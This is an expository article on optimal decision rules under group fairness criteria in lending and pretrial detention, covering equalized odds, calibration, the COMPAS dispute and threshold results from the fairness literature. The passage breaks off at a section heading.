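# The best decision rule under a group fairness criterion: equalized odds, calibration, sufficiency and utility-based alternatives

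## Predictions, decisions and the fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness research studies decisions about people that are based on statistical predictions. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, courts to decide on release before trial, and insurers to set premiums. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, adds job interviews and college admissions. In each case, someone estimates how likely a person is to repay, reoffend or do well, and the estimate is then turned into a decision. Group fairness is the branch that compares groups, usually by race or sex, on some statistic of these decisions, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. A fairness criterion requires the statistic to be equal across groups. There are several criteria, they conflict with one another, and each changes which decision rule is best for the decision maker.

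### A bank with no fairness requirement

Take a bank that offers one standard loan. It gains b if the borrower repays and loses c if the borrower defaults. A refusal brings it nothing. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, D = 1 for a loan and D = 0 for a refusal. The bank does not know Y when it decides. It does know the success probability p, which is the probability that Y = 1 given all the information about the applicant. Its expected gain from lending is then

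p × b − (1 − p) × c = (b + c) × p − c,

and this is positive exactly when

p > c / (b + c).

The right-hand side is the bank's break-even probability; call it t. With b = 7 and c = 3, t is 0.3. An applicant with p = 0.5 is worth 2 to the bank on average, and one with p = 0.2 costs it 1. Since the bank's total is just the sum over the people it accepts, it does best by accepting everyone above t and nobody below. Its average gain per applicant, or expected utility, is

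U = (b + c) × E[D × (p − t)],

where E stands for the average over all applicants. Group membership appears nowhere in the formula, except through whatever it contributed to p. A rule that accepts everyone above some cut-off is a lower-bound threshold rule, and the unconstrained optimum is a single one for the whole population.

The numbers 7 and 3 were chosen for convenience and are not realistic. In the textbook chapter *Classification* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), the loss on a default is six times the gain from a repaid loan, which puts the break-even probability of repayment at 6/7, or about 0.86. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* by Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) also includes the profit that the bank could earn by investing elsewhere. If that profit were 1, the threshold would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. The version without this profit is enough for everything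 that follows.

The same reasoning applies outside lending. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive the same kind of rule for courts deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They express the cost of detaining one person as a number of violent crimes prevented, and the best rule detains everyone whose probability of committing such a crime exceeds that cost.

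### The prediction and the decision

The bank's rule compares a probability p, estimated from data about past borrowers, with a threshold t, set by the terms of the loan. A model tuned for accuracy that outputs only "will repay" or "will default" in effect sets the threshold at one half, which is right only when b equals c. If a bank with t = 0.3 relied on such a model, it would turn away applicants with p between 0.3 and 0.5, although lending to them is profitable on average. A bank with t = 0.86 would lend to applicants with p between 0.5 and 0.86, and lose money on them on average.

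Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, not of the prediction model. A prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. If the bank raises its interest rate and repayment behavior stays the same, b goes up and t goes down. Different people then get loans, and every comparison between groups may shift, even though the model has not changed. Often, a data science department or an outside software company builds the model, while managers responsible for profit set the decision rule. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore assign the choice of a fairness criterion to the decision maker. They make the modeler responsible for supplying what the decision maker needs to meet that criterion: usable probabilities, checked separately for each group, and their distribution within each group.

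There is still good reason to place requirements on the score itself. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, its users have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently. A company that sells a score to many courts or banks also cannot know which threshold each of them will apply, so it can only vouch for properties that do not depend on the threshold. Requirements on the score and requirements on the decisions are both sensible, but people make a mistake when they treat a property of the score as a property of the decisions.

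### The standard criteria

Let A = 0 and A = 1 mark two groups of applicants. The base rate π_a is the share of group a that would repay. An expression such as P(D = 1 | Y = 1) means the share of people with Y = 1 who have D = 1.

Statistical parity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

Statistical parity takes no account of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They add that when base rates differ, statistical parity prevents even a bank with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who will repay. A softer variant, conditional statistical parity, compares only applicants who are alike in some legitimate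 respect, such as the amount of credit they request.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which also goes by the name of separation. It requires the value of

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a)

to be the same in both groups, both when y is 1 and when y is 0.

For y = 1, the expression is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of applicants who would repay that receive a loan. For y = 0, it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of applicants who would default that receive a loan. Under equalized odds, an applicant who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group, and so does an applicant who would default. With perfect foresight, lending to exactly the applicants who would repay always satisfies equalized odds. Equal opportunity is weaker because it requires only the TPR to be equal across groups, so applicants who would default can have different chances of a loan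 in each group.

The next criteria turn the comparison round. They start from the decision and look at the outcome. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of repayers among the people who got a loan, and PPV parity requires

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1).

The bank's borrowers then repay at the same rate in both groups. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of people who would have repaid among those the bank refused, and FOR parity requires

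P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = 1).

For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency means equal positive predictive values (PPV parity) and equal false omission rates (FOR parity) across groups. Under FOR parity, a refusal is equally likely to be a mistake in both groups. Barocas and colleagues trace equal predictive values to a 1971 article on employment testing by Einhorn and Bass.

Group calibration, finally, concerns a score S and not a decision:

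P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and both groups.

If a score is calibrated within each group, sixty of every hundred applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, whichever group they come from. The textbook uses the word "sufficiency" for a closely related property of scores. However, decisions made by applying a single cut-off to a calibrated score generally don't satisfy sufficiency, because the groups end up with different positive predictive values (PPVs).

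In practice, nobody expects exact equality. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) measures unfairness under each criterion as the absolute difference between the groups, so a rule can be more or less fair. These criteria are all based on counts of people and errors, while others are based on what a decision is worth to the person who receives it.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 applicants in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay. The bank's decisions satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups.

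| | Would repay | Accepted among these | Would default | Accepted among these | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 48/56 = 86% | 12/44 = 27% |
| Group 1 | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 | 24/38 = 63% | 6/62 = 10% |

The bank makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but its loans in group 1 go bad far more often because group 1 contains more people who would default. The bank approves 20 percent of such people in each group, so it makes more bad loans in group 1. To raise the PPV of group 1 to 86 percent without turning away any more repayers, the bank would have to cut its bad loans there from 14 to 4. This would lower the FPR of group 1 to about 6 percent, which would violate equalized odds because the FPR of the other group would still be 20 percent.

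The general result takes only a few lines. In a group with base rate π, the accepted repayers make up a share π × TPR of the group, and the accepted defaulters a share (1 − π) × FPR. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among the accepted is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states this identity in terms of the false negative rate (1 − TPR) instead of the TPR. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are the same for both, so the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their values of π / (1 − π). The FPRs therefore differ if the base rates do. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives two exceptions, which are decisions with no false positives (none of a bank's borrowers default) and decisions with no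 true positives (all of them default).

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores. They ask for group calibration together with two "balance" conditions: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. Call these two averages m₁ and m₀. In a calibrated score the average over a whole group equals its base rate, so

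π = π × m₁ + (1 − π) × m₀, and therefore π × (1 − m₁) = (1 − π) × m₀.

If the base rates differ, one pair of averages can satisfy this for both groups only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* notes that the argument still works under a weaker form of calibration, in which the average score can miss the base rate as long as it misses by the same amount in both groups. It credits this version to Stewart and colleagues (2024).

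None of this depends on computers. A loan officer who decides by instinct is subject to the same arithmetic.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica tested it in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), which followed 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, for two years and treated every score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Unlike in the bank example, 1 is the unfavorable value here. Y = 1 means the person reoffended, D = 1 means a higher-risk label, and a false positive is someone labeled higher-risk who did not reoffend. The FOR column below is calculated from ProPublica's counts.

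| | Base rate | FPR | False negative rate | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% | 35% |
| White defendants | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% | 29% |

ProPublica compared error rates and found the tool biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that error rates were the wrong test. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) reports that the company considered PPV and FOR the appropriate measures and said COMPAS did equally well on them for both groups. The values were not quite equal (63% against 59% for PPV and 35% against 29% for FOR), but the gaps were much smaller than those in the error rates. ProPublica replied that the test might look fine to the judges who use it, but that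 it looks very different to the defendants it wrongly labels.

Both sides' figures were correct, and the identity explains how that was possible. With the white base rate and the PPV and TPR of black defendants, it gives an FPR of 27 percent. So even if COMPAS had had that same PPV and TPR for both races, its false positive rate would have been 45 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova concludes more generally that when a tool satisfies PPV parity but base rates differ between groups, at least one error rate must differ too.

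*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the data that inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also distorts the predictive values that Northpointe's defense relies on, but it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates.

Algebra cannot show which side had the better criterion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that it depends on the use. There is a strong case for equal FPRs when a false positive means that a court locks up someone who would not have offended. A clinical score that a physician reads with one threshold in mind is unusable without calibration.

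### The best rule under one criterion

Suppose, then, that a decision maker has settled on one criterion, whether from conviction or because the law requires it. Many rules will satisfy it. A bank that refuses everybody meets statistical parity and equalized odds at a stroke, and earns nothing. What it needs is the most profitable rule among those that qualify. Let d(p, a) be the probability with which the bank accepts an applicant from group a whose success probability is p. The problem is to choose d so as to

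maximize (b + c) × E[d(p, A) × (p − t)], subject to the chosen criterion.

The bank can decide some cases at random by setting d between 0 and 1. This approach is called post-processing because the bank changes only the rule that turns the prediction model's output into decisions.

A single threshold at t is optimal when there is no constraint, but it normally violates whichever criterion the bank has adopted. The optimal rule under a constraint depends on the criterion. It could be the obvious replacement, a lower-bound threshold for each group, but it could also involve lotteries or an upper-bound threshold rule, which accepts everyone below a cut-off and so refuses the strongest applicants in a group.

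For simplicity, the set-up assumes that the bank knows p exactly, that b and c are the same for every loan, and that only immediate gains and losses count, not lending's long-term effects on a neighborhood. Corbett-Davies and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues also assume that each group has some members at every level of p and no large cluster at any single value. Without clusters, the bank can meet a required acceptance rate exactly by adjusting a group's cut-off.

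## Equalized odds: separate thresholds, and coin flips for some groups

Hardt and colleagues worked out the best rule under equalized odds in the same paper that proposed the criterion. They defend the criterion on the grounds that it makes the decision maker bear the burden of bad predictions. Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds, so the criterion costs a bank money only when its predictions are imperfect. Suppose a lender knows little about a small minority. With no constraint, learning more may not be profitable, and good borrowers in that minority go without loans. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for the minority restrict the lender's decisions about everyone else, and it loses money until it predicts better. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, which they think is right because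 a bank, unlike an applicant, can invest in better data.

### The ROC curve

Any cut-off on the success probability gives a group one false positive rate (FPR) and one true positive rate (TPR), which can be plotted as a point with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. As the cut-off falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. This path is the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Perfect prediction would reach the top left corner, (0, 1). A lottery that uses no information about the applicants stays on the diagonal, because it accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

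The curve has a simple slope. When the bank lowers its cut-off to just below s, the newcomers all have a success probability of about s. A share s of them would repay and a share 1 − s would default. They add to the TPR in proportion to s / π_a, and to the FPR in proportion to (1 − s) / (1 − π_a), where π_a is the group's base rate. The slope at that point is therefore

s / (1 − s) × (1 − π_a) / π_a.

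It falls as s falls, so the curve starts steep and flattens out, bulging toward the top left. The better the bank can tell repayers from defaulters in a group, the larger the bulge.

### The best common point

A bank can reach points off the curve by choosing between cut-offs at random. If it applies one cut-off with probability w and another with probability 1 − w, its error rates are weighted averages of the rates at the two cut-offs, so they lie on the straight line between those two points. Such mixtures reach every point between the curve and the diagonal. This region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The bank can also reach points below the diagonal, but a plain lottery does better.

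Equalized odds requires the same FPR and the same TPR in both groups, so the bank needs a point that lies in both regions. At a common point, its profit per applicant is

U = b × π × TPR − c × (1 − π) × FPR,

with b and c as before and π now the base rate of all applicants together. A higher TPR and a lower FPR both raise the profit, so the best point lies on the upper-left boundary of the overlap. At each FPR, that boundary follows whichever group's curve is lower. The group for which prediction is worst therefore sets the limit for everyone.

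The bank must then bring each group to the chosen point. One fixed threshold is enough for a group whose curve passes through that point. If the curve passes above it, no single threshold gives the right pair of rates, so the bank must mix two. Suppose the common point is (0.2, 0.6), and in the better-predicted group a strict cut-off gives (0.1, 0.51) and a lenient one gives (0.6, 0.96). Using the strict cut-off 80 percent of the time and the lenient one 20 percent of the time gives (0.2, 0.6). Applicants above the strict cut-off always get a loan, those below the lenient one never do, and those in between have a 20 percent chance.

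When the two curves happen to cross at the best point, neither group needs a coin.

### An example with a yes-or-no prediction

The same method works when the bank has only a model's prediction of "will repay" or "will default". Suppose the prediction reaches (0.2, 0.6) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.8) in group 1. Each group's region is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the prediction's own point, and the point the bank reaches by doing the opposite of the prediction. Group 0's region lies inside group 1's. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and half of each group would repay, the best common point is (0.2, 0.6).

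Group 0 stays where it is. To bring group 1 down to the same point, the bank follows the prediction with probability x, accepts regardless with probability y, and refuses regardless the rest of the time. The two rates have to come out right:

0.2x + y = 0.2 and 0.8x + y = 0.6.

Subtracting gives 0.6x = 0.4, so x = 2/3 and y = 1/15. The bank follows the prediction two thirds of the time, ignores it and accepts 1 time in 15, and ignores it and refuses 4 times in 15.

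| Group 1 | Applicants | Accepted by following the prediction | Accepted after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 300 | 240 | 160 + 20 = 180 |
| Would default | 300 | 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The bank makes as many bad loans as before and 60 fewer good ones. If each repaid loan earns 1 and each default costs 1, its profit in group 1 falls from 180 to 120.

### When the coin is needed

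Equal opportunity requires only the TPR to match. On the plot, the two groups must be at the same height, but one can be further left than the other. Each group can therefore stay on its own curve, using one fixed threshold and no coin flips. Each group's loss is a convex function of its TPR, so Hardt and colleagues find the best shared TPR with a simple numerical search.

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) show that a rule that doesn't use chance satisfies equalized odds exactly when it accepts the same share of each group's repayers and the same share of each group's defaulters. Tuning a rule for accuracy does nothing to ensure that it meets this condition. They also show that, under mild assumptions, some nontrivial rule always satisfies equalized odds if chance is allowed. The bank can avoid using chance if no large cluster of applicants shares the same success probability.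 It can accept applicants in some narrow bands of success probability and refuse those in between, choosing the bands so that the acceptance rates for repayers and for defaulters match across groups. It would then deliberately refuse some people who are better risks than others it accepts from the same group.

When people cluster at the same success probability, the best rule can require coin flips even under statistical parity, as Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) show by example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. Everyone in group 0 has a success probability of 0.75. In group 1, which is equally large, half have 0.5 and half have 0. Without randomization, the bank must accept all of group 0 or none of it, so under statistical parity it must accept everybody or nobody, and half of its decisions are wrong either way. If it accepts the better half of group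 1 and a random half of group 0, three eighths are wrong.

Agarwal and Deshpande note that a randomized rule can give the same person different decisions on different occasions. An applicant who loses the draw may apply again, and if the bank draws afresh each time, the error rates it balanced across groups no longer hold. The bank could fix one draw per person, but still nothing in the applicant's file would explain the refusal.

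### Why the success probability and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that once a bank knows an applicant's success probability, it cannot use details such as income or length of credit history to satisfy the criterion at a smaller loss.

Take any rule f(x, a) that uses an applicant's full file x and group a, and that satisfies the criterion. Replace it with a rule that looks only at p and a, and accepts with the average probability that f gave to applicants with the same p in the same group:

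d(p, a) = E[f(X, a) | p, a].

Y is either 0 or 1, and p is the probability that it is 1 given the whole file. Among people with the same p and the same group, the rest of the file therefore does not help predict who will repay. The old rule may have favored some of these people over others, but those it favored repay at the same rate as the rest. So the new rule produces the same share of every combination of group, decision and outcome as the old one, which means it earns the same profit and has the same TPR and FPR in each group. This holds for any starting rule, including the best one.

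The proof covers every criterion that depends only on group, decision and outcome, including statistical parity and equal predictive values. It does not cover conditional statistical parity, which also depends on another variable, such as the amount of credit requested. The proof shows that the rule uses only p and a, but it does not determine the rule's form, which need not be a threshold.

This result depends on p being the true probability, although Hardt and colleagues bound the loss for a score that is only close to it. A yes-or-no prediction cannot replace p. In the example above, group 0's prediction reaches no higher than the straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.6) and from there to (1, 1), while a full curve through (0.2, 0.6) would rise above both. This explains why Tang and Zhang find that correcting a finished yes-or-no prediction can do worse than building equalized odds into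 training, and never does better.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues compared the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 18 percent of people with that score default. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at a success probability of 0.82, which means a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times what a good one earns.

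| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate score cut-offs, each where 82% of the group repays | 100% |
| One score cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule sets a different score cut-off for each group because the same score corresponds to different repayment rates across groups. These cut-offs all correspond to the same probability of repayment, which is the single threshold from the bank example. Under both this rule and a single score cut-off for everyone, black applicants who would repay had a much harder time getting a loan than other applicants who would repay. Statistical parity reversed this difference.

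Equalized odds cost the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The score predicted default best for white applicants, and under equal opportunity the lender could still use that accuracy to reject white applicants who would default. Under equalized odds, it had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. The lender also became more cautious, and people in all four groups who would have repaid were slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

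The percentages are best read as a ranking, because they count default on any account. That is far more common than default on a particular new loan, which was about 2 percent at the 620 cut-off. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

### Two explanations that no such test can separate

Hardt and colleagues also set out a limit of their own criterion, using two imagined worlds.

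In one scenario, repayment varies with group membership, and the bank has two pieces of information about each applicant. One, such as the language spoken at home, reveals only the applicant's group. The other, such as financial activity, is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, so it raises or lowers applicants' scores based on their group. This looks like profiling and violates equalized odds. A score that uses only financial activity satisfies equalized odds.

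In the other world, the groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which few people would call profiling, but it also violates equalized odds. The bank has to adjust each person's score for their group to satisfy equalized odds, which is a form of affirmative action.

The two worlds can produce identical data. Suppose group and outcome are each coded as +1 or −1, and about 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other repay. In the profiling world, financial activity equals the outcome plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the best score is activity plus the group code. In the wealth world, wealth has the same distribution within each group as that best score, and the chance of repayment depends on it in the same way. Group, outcome, best score and corrected score then have the same joint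 distribution in both worlds, so any test that uses only these quantities, including tests of statistical parity and calibration, gives the same result in both. Adding the other features to the data doesn't help distinguish the worlds unless someone knows what those features mean.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of equalized odds warrants investigation but doesn't prove discrimination, and that passing the test doesn't prove fairness. They defend the group adjustment even in the wealth world, because it still gives the decision maker a reason to predict better. That defense is weaker than the one they give for the profiling world, because if wealth is all that matters for repayment, there may be no better data to get.

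### Worse service for one group to match another

In the yes-or-no example, 60 people in group 1 who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group 0 gains one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down and argues that it often results from enforcing equal performance between groups. The paper traces it to strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality. On that view, lowering the better-off group closes the gap just as well as raising the worse-off one. The paper objects that researchers adopted this view by default, without arguing for it in any particular case, and so created avoidable harm for everyone involved.

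Hardt and colleagues' main reply would be that the loss gives the bank an incentive to make better predictions for group 0, and that once it does, it can improve results for both groups. But their claim that the burden shifts to the decision maker is only partly true. The bank loses 60 units of profit, and 60 creditworthy people lose a loan. Those people can't improve the bank's data on group 0 and must wait until the bank does. Hardt and colleagues do say that a decision maker should apply their correction only after it has run out of ways to collect better features and more data.

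The example also makes equalized odds look worse than it sometimes is, because it gives both groups the same base rate. Suppose instead that gains and losses are equal, so the bank breaks even at a success probability of 0.5, and that one third of group 0 would repay but half of all applicants would. Group 0 still has the lower curve. The slope of that curve at the best common point is c × (1 − π) / (b × π) = 1. The slope formula then gives s / (1 − s) × 2 = 1, so group 0's cut-off is s = 1/3. The bank now lends to people in group 0 with success probabilities between 1/3 and 1/2, whom it would otherwise refuse. Creditworthy people in the badly predicted group gain from this, while the bank loses money on the added loans on average.

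When the groups have equal base rates but different curves, the objection still holds. A decision maker can reduce the damage by choosing equal opportunity, which lets each group stay on its own curve, or by allowing a small gap between the groups.

### Explicit thresholds and partial fairness

Later work replaced the search for a best point with formulas, and extended them to approximately fair rules. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) traded accuracy against statistical parity or equal opportunity at a chosen rate. They found that if the rule may use group membership, the best one has a constant threshold for each group. They also showed that the loss from changing a decision is proportional to the distance between that person's success probability and the break-even point, so the best fair rule changes decisions about borderline applicants first.

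Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) gave explicit thresholds for any permitted gap in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about finding the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. The idea is to put a price λ on the gap between the groups. Write q₀ and q₁ for the groups' shares of all applicants; t is the break-even probability, as before. Under statistical parity, the bank maximizes

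E[D × (p − t)] − λ × (acceptance rate of group 1 − acceptance rate of group 0).

Accepting one more person from group 1 widens the gap in proportion to 1/q₁, so that person must be worth more than λ/q₁. Accepting someone from group 0 narrows it. The thresholds are

t + λ/q₁ for group 1, and t − λ/q₀ for group 0.

With t = 0.5, λ = 0.045 and group 1 making up 90 percent of applicants, the thresholds are 0.55 for group 1 and 0.05 for the minority. The minority's threshold moves nine times as far from t because changing a small group's acceptance rate by one percentage point affects fewer people, so it reduces total utility less.

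Under equal opportunity only repayers count toward the gap, and the thresholds become

t / (1 − λ/(q₁π₁)) for group 1, and t / (1 + λ/(q₀π₀)) for group 0.

The gap shrinks steadily as the penalty moves away from zero, so a computer can quickly find the smallest penalty that brings the gap within the permitted size. Zeng and colleagues also prove that the loss curve is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap adds at least as much loss as the one before.

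Equalized odds needs two prices, λ for the gap in TPR and μ for the gap in FPR. The bank accepts a member of group 1 if

p − t > λ × p / (q₁π₁) + μ × (1 − p) / (q₁(1 − π₁)).

Both sides are straight lines in p. They normally cross at most once, which gives a single cut-off. But they coincide whenever the best point lies strictly inside group 1's region. The bank then does equally well by accepting or refusing any member of group 1, once the fairness constraint is accounted for. The formula therefore doesn't determine a rule, and the bank has to mix thresholds as Hardt and colleagues described.

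Zeng and colleagues state a theorem for equalized odds that gives each group one fixed cut-off for any positive tolerance. The theorem cannot hold for all pairs of groups. If one group's ROC curve lies well above the other's and the tolerance is small, two fixed cut-offs can satisfy the criterion only toward the ends of the curves, where the bank lends to few people or to nearly everyone. The bank then earns more by choosing at random between thresholds.

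Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, avoid the difficulty by assumption. They start from the unconstrained decision and give each applicant two "bias scores", one for each error rate. Each score compares the change in the gap from reversing the decision with the accuracy lost. The best rule reverses the decision when a weighted sum of the two scores passes a limit. Their proof requires the scores to spread out continuously in two dimensions, which can happen when the rule doesn't use group membership. When it does, the scores for each group lie on a straight line. The limit can fall exactly on that line, in which case the rule needs coin flips again.

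Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, drop this assumption and allow more than two possible decisions. Their rule gives each option an adjusted score and picks the highest, breaking ties at random where the constraint requires it. The result covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) also treated many classes, and with only two classes its result reduces to a shifted threshold for each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar corrections for several sensitive features at once, such as race and sex.

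With explicit thresholds, if a regulator tightens the permitted gap after a company has deployed its model, the company can recalculate two thresholds and leave the model alone. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses the statistical parity formula this way, and trains the model beforehand so that later adjustments reduce accuracy less. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the formulas to estimate the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve at each size of gap, from only a list of success probabilities and group labels. A developer can then see how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from the fairness criterion and how much from the model. The estimates cover statistical parity and equal opportunity, where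 one Lagrange multiplier and one threshold per group are enough.

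## One threshold for everyone: the case against constraining the rule

Satisfying a fairness criterion mainly reduces a bank's profit, but when a court satisfies one, much of the harm falls on victims of crimes it could have prevented and on defendants it would otherwise have released. In their 2017 paper on the court setting, Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best rule under each of three criteria, estimated how much harm each would cause in one Florida county, and argued that there is a good case for a single threshold being the fair rule as well as the efficient one.

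### A court's objective and its best rule

Judges across the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. Here Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, p is the probability of that, and D = 1 means detention. As before, k is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The objective is

U = E[D × Y] − k × E[D] = E[D × (p − k)].

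The first term counts the violent crimes prevented, and the second counts the people detained, each weighted by k. If k is 0.25, society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects. It also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful.

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is a single threshold at k for everyone, as it was for the bank. The theorem also gives the best rule under each fairness criterion.

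| Criterion | Best rule |
|---|---|
| None | One threshold, k, for everyone |
| Statistical parity | One threshold per group |
| Equal false positive rates | One threshold per group, at different values from those for statistical parity |
| Conditional statistical parity | One threshold for each combination of group and legitimate factor, such as number of prior convictions |

These are all lower-bound threshold rules, and none of them requires randomization if risk has a continuous distribution within each group. The theorem does not cover full equalized odds.

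Statistical parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, so the best rule therefore sets one risk cut-off per group.

The argument for equal false positive rates takes more steps. Suppose a court satisfies this criterion, but in one group it detains people with a 20 percent risk of offending while releasing people with a 60 percent risk. If it releases ten of the low-risk detainees, on average eight will not offend and two will. It can then detain twenty people with a 60 percent risk, of whom on average eight would not have offended and twelve would. The false positive rate (FPR) stays the same because the court still detains as many people who would not have offended. It detains ten more people overall and prevents ten more crimes (twelve minus two), a gain of 10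 × (1 − k). Any rule that allows such a swap can be improved, so the best rule must be a threshold within each group.

Since the swap does not change the FPR, thresholds are also optimal when the law permits a small gap between the groups. They remain optimal when the court decides in advance how many people to detain, as in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' study of real data.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

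They used records ProPublica had collected on defendants in Broward County. They kept black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of arrest, and left out ordinary traffic cases. Each record also had to show either a new arrest for a violent crime within two years, or at least two years out of custody without one. This left 3,377 people.

COMPAS scores come in only ten steps, and the company did not fit them to Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore estimated risk with their own logistic regression on all the available features except race. Given one random person who reoffended and one who did not, the model rates the reoffender as riskier 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. This measure is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. Adding race did not improve the model.

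Every rule in the comparison detains 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For conditional statistical parity, the only legitimate factor was the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands. The researchers fitted the model and the thresholds on a random 70 percent of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 such splits.

| Criterion | Low-risk people among those detained | Added violent crime by released defendants |
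|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Both columns are relative to the single threshold. "Low-risk" people are those the single threshold would have released. Because the number of detainees stays the same, each low-risk person detained takes the place of a riskier person who is released.

A drawback of the single threshold is that it detains 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

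The study shows that, in one population, the groups' risks differ enough for these criteria to change many decisions. It does not forecast what would happen if a court adopted one of them. The baseline is an ideal rule applied without exception, while real judges use their discretion, so a constrained rule could allow 9 percent more violent crime than the ideal and still do better than the judges. The sample also leaves out people who spent the period in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if free. The data cover two years of freedom after a COMPAS score rather than the wait for a trial, and they record arrests, which can differ from crimes in ways that depend on race.

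The size of the loss also depends on the researchers' choices. If they had counted every feature as legitimate, conditional statistical parity would have imposed no constraint and caused no loss. The theorem also does not determine how large the loss will be elsewhere. It may be small in programs that use predictions to allocate scarce help, for example in education or mental health.

### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

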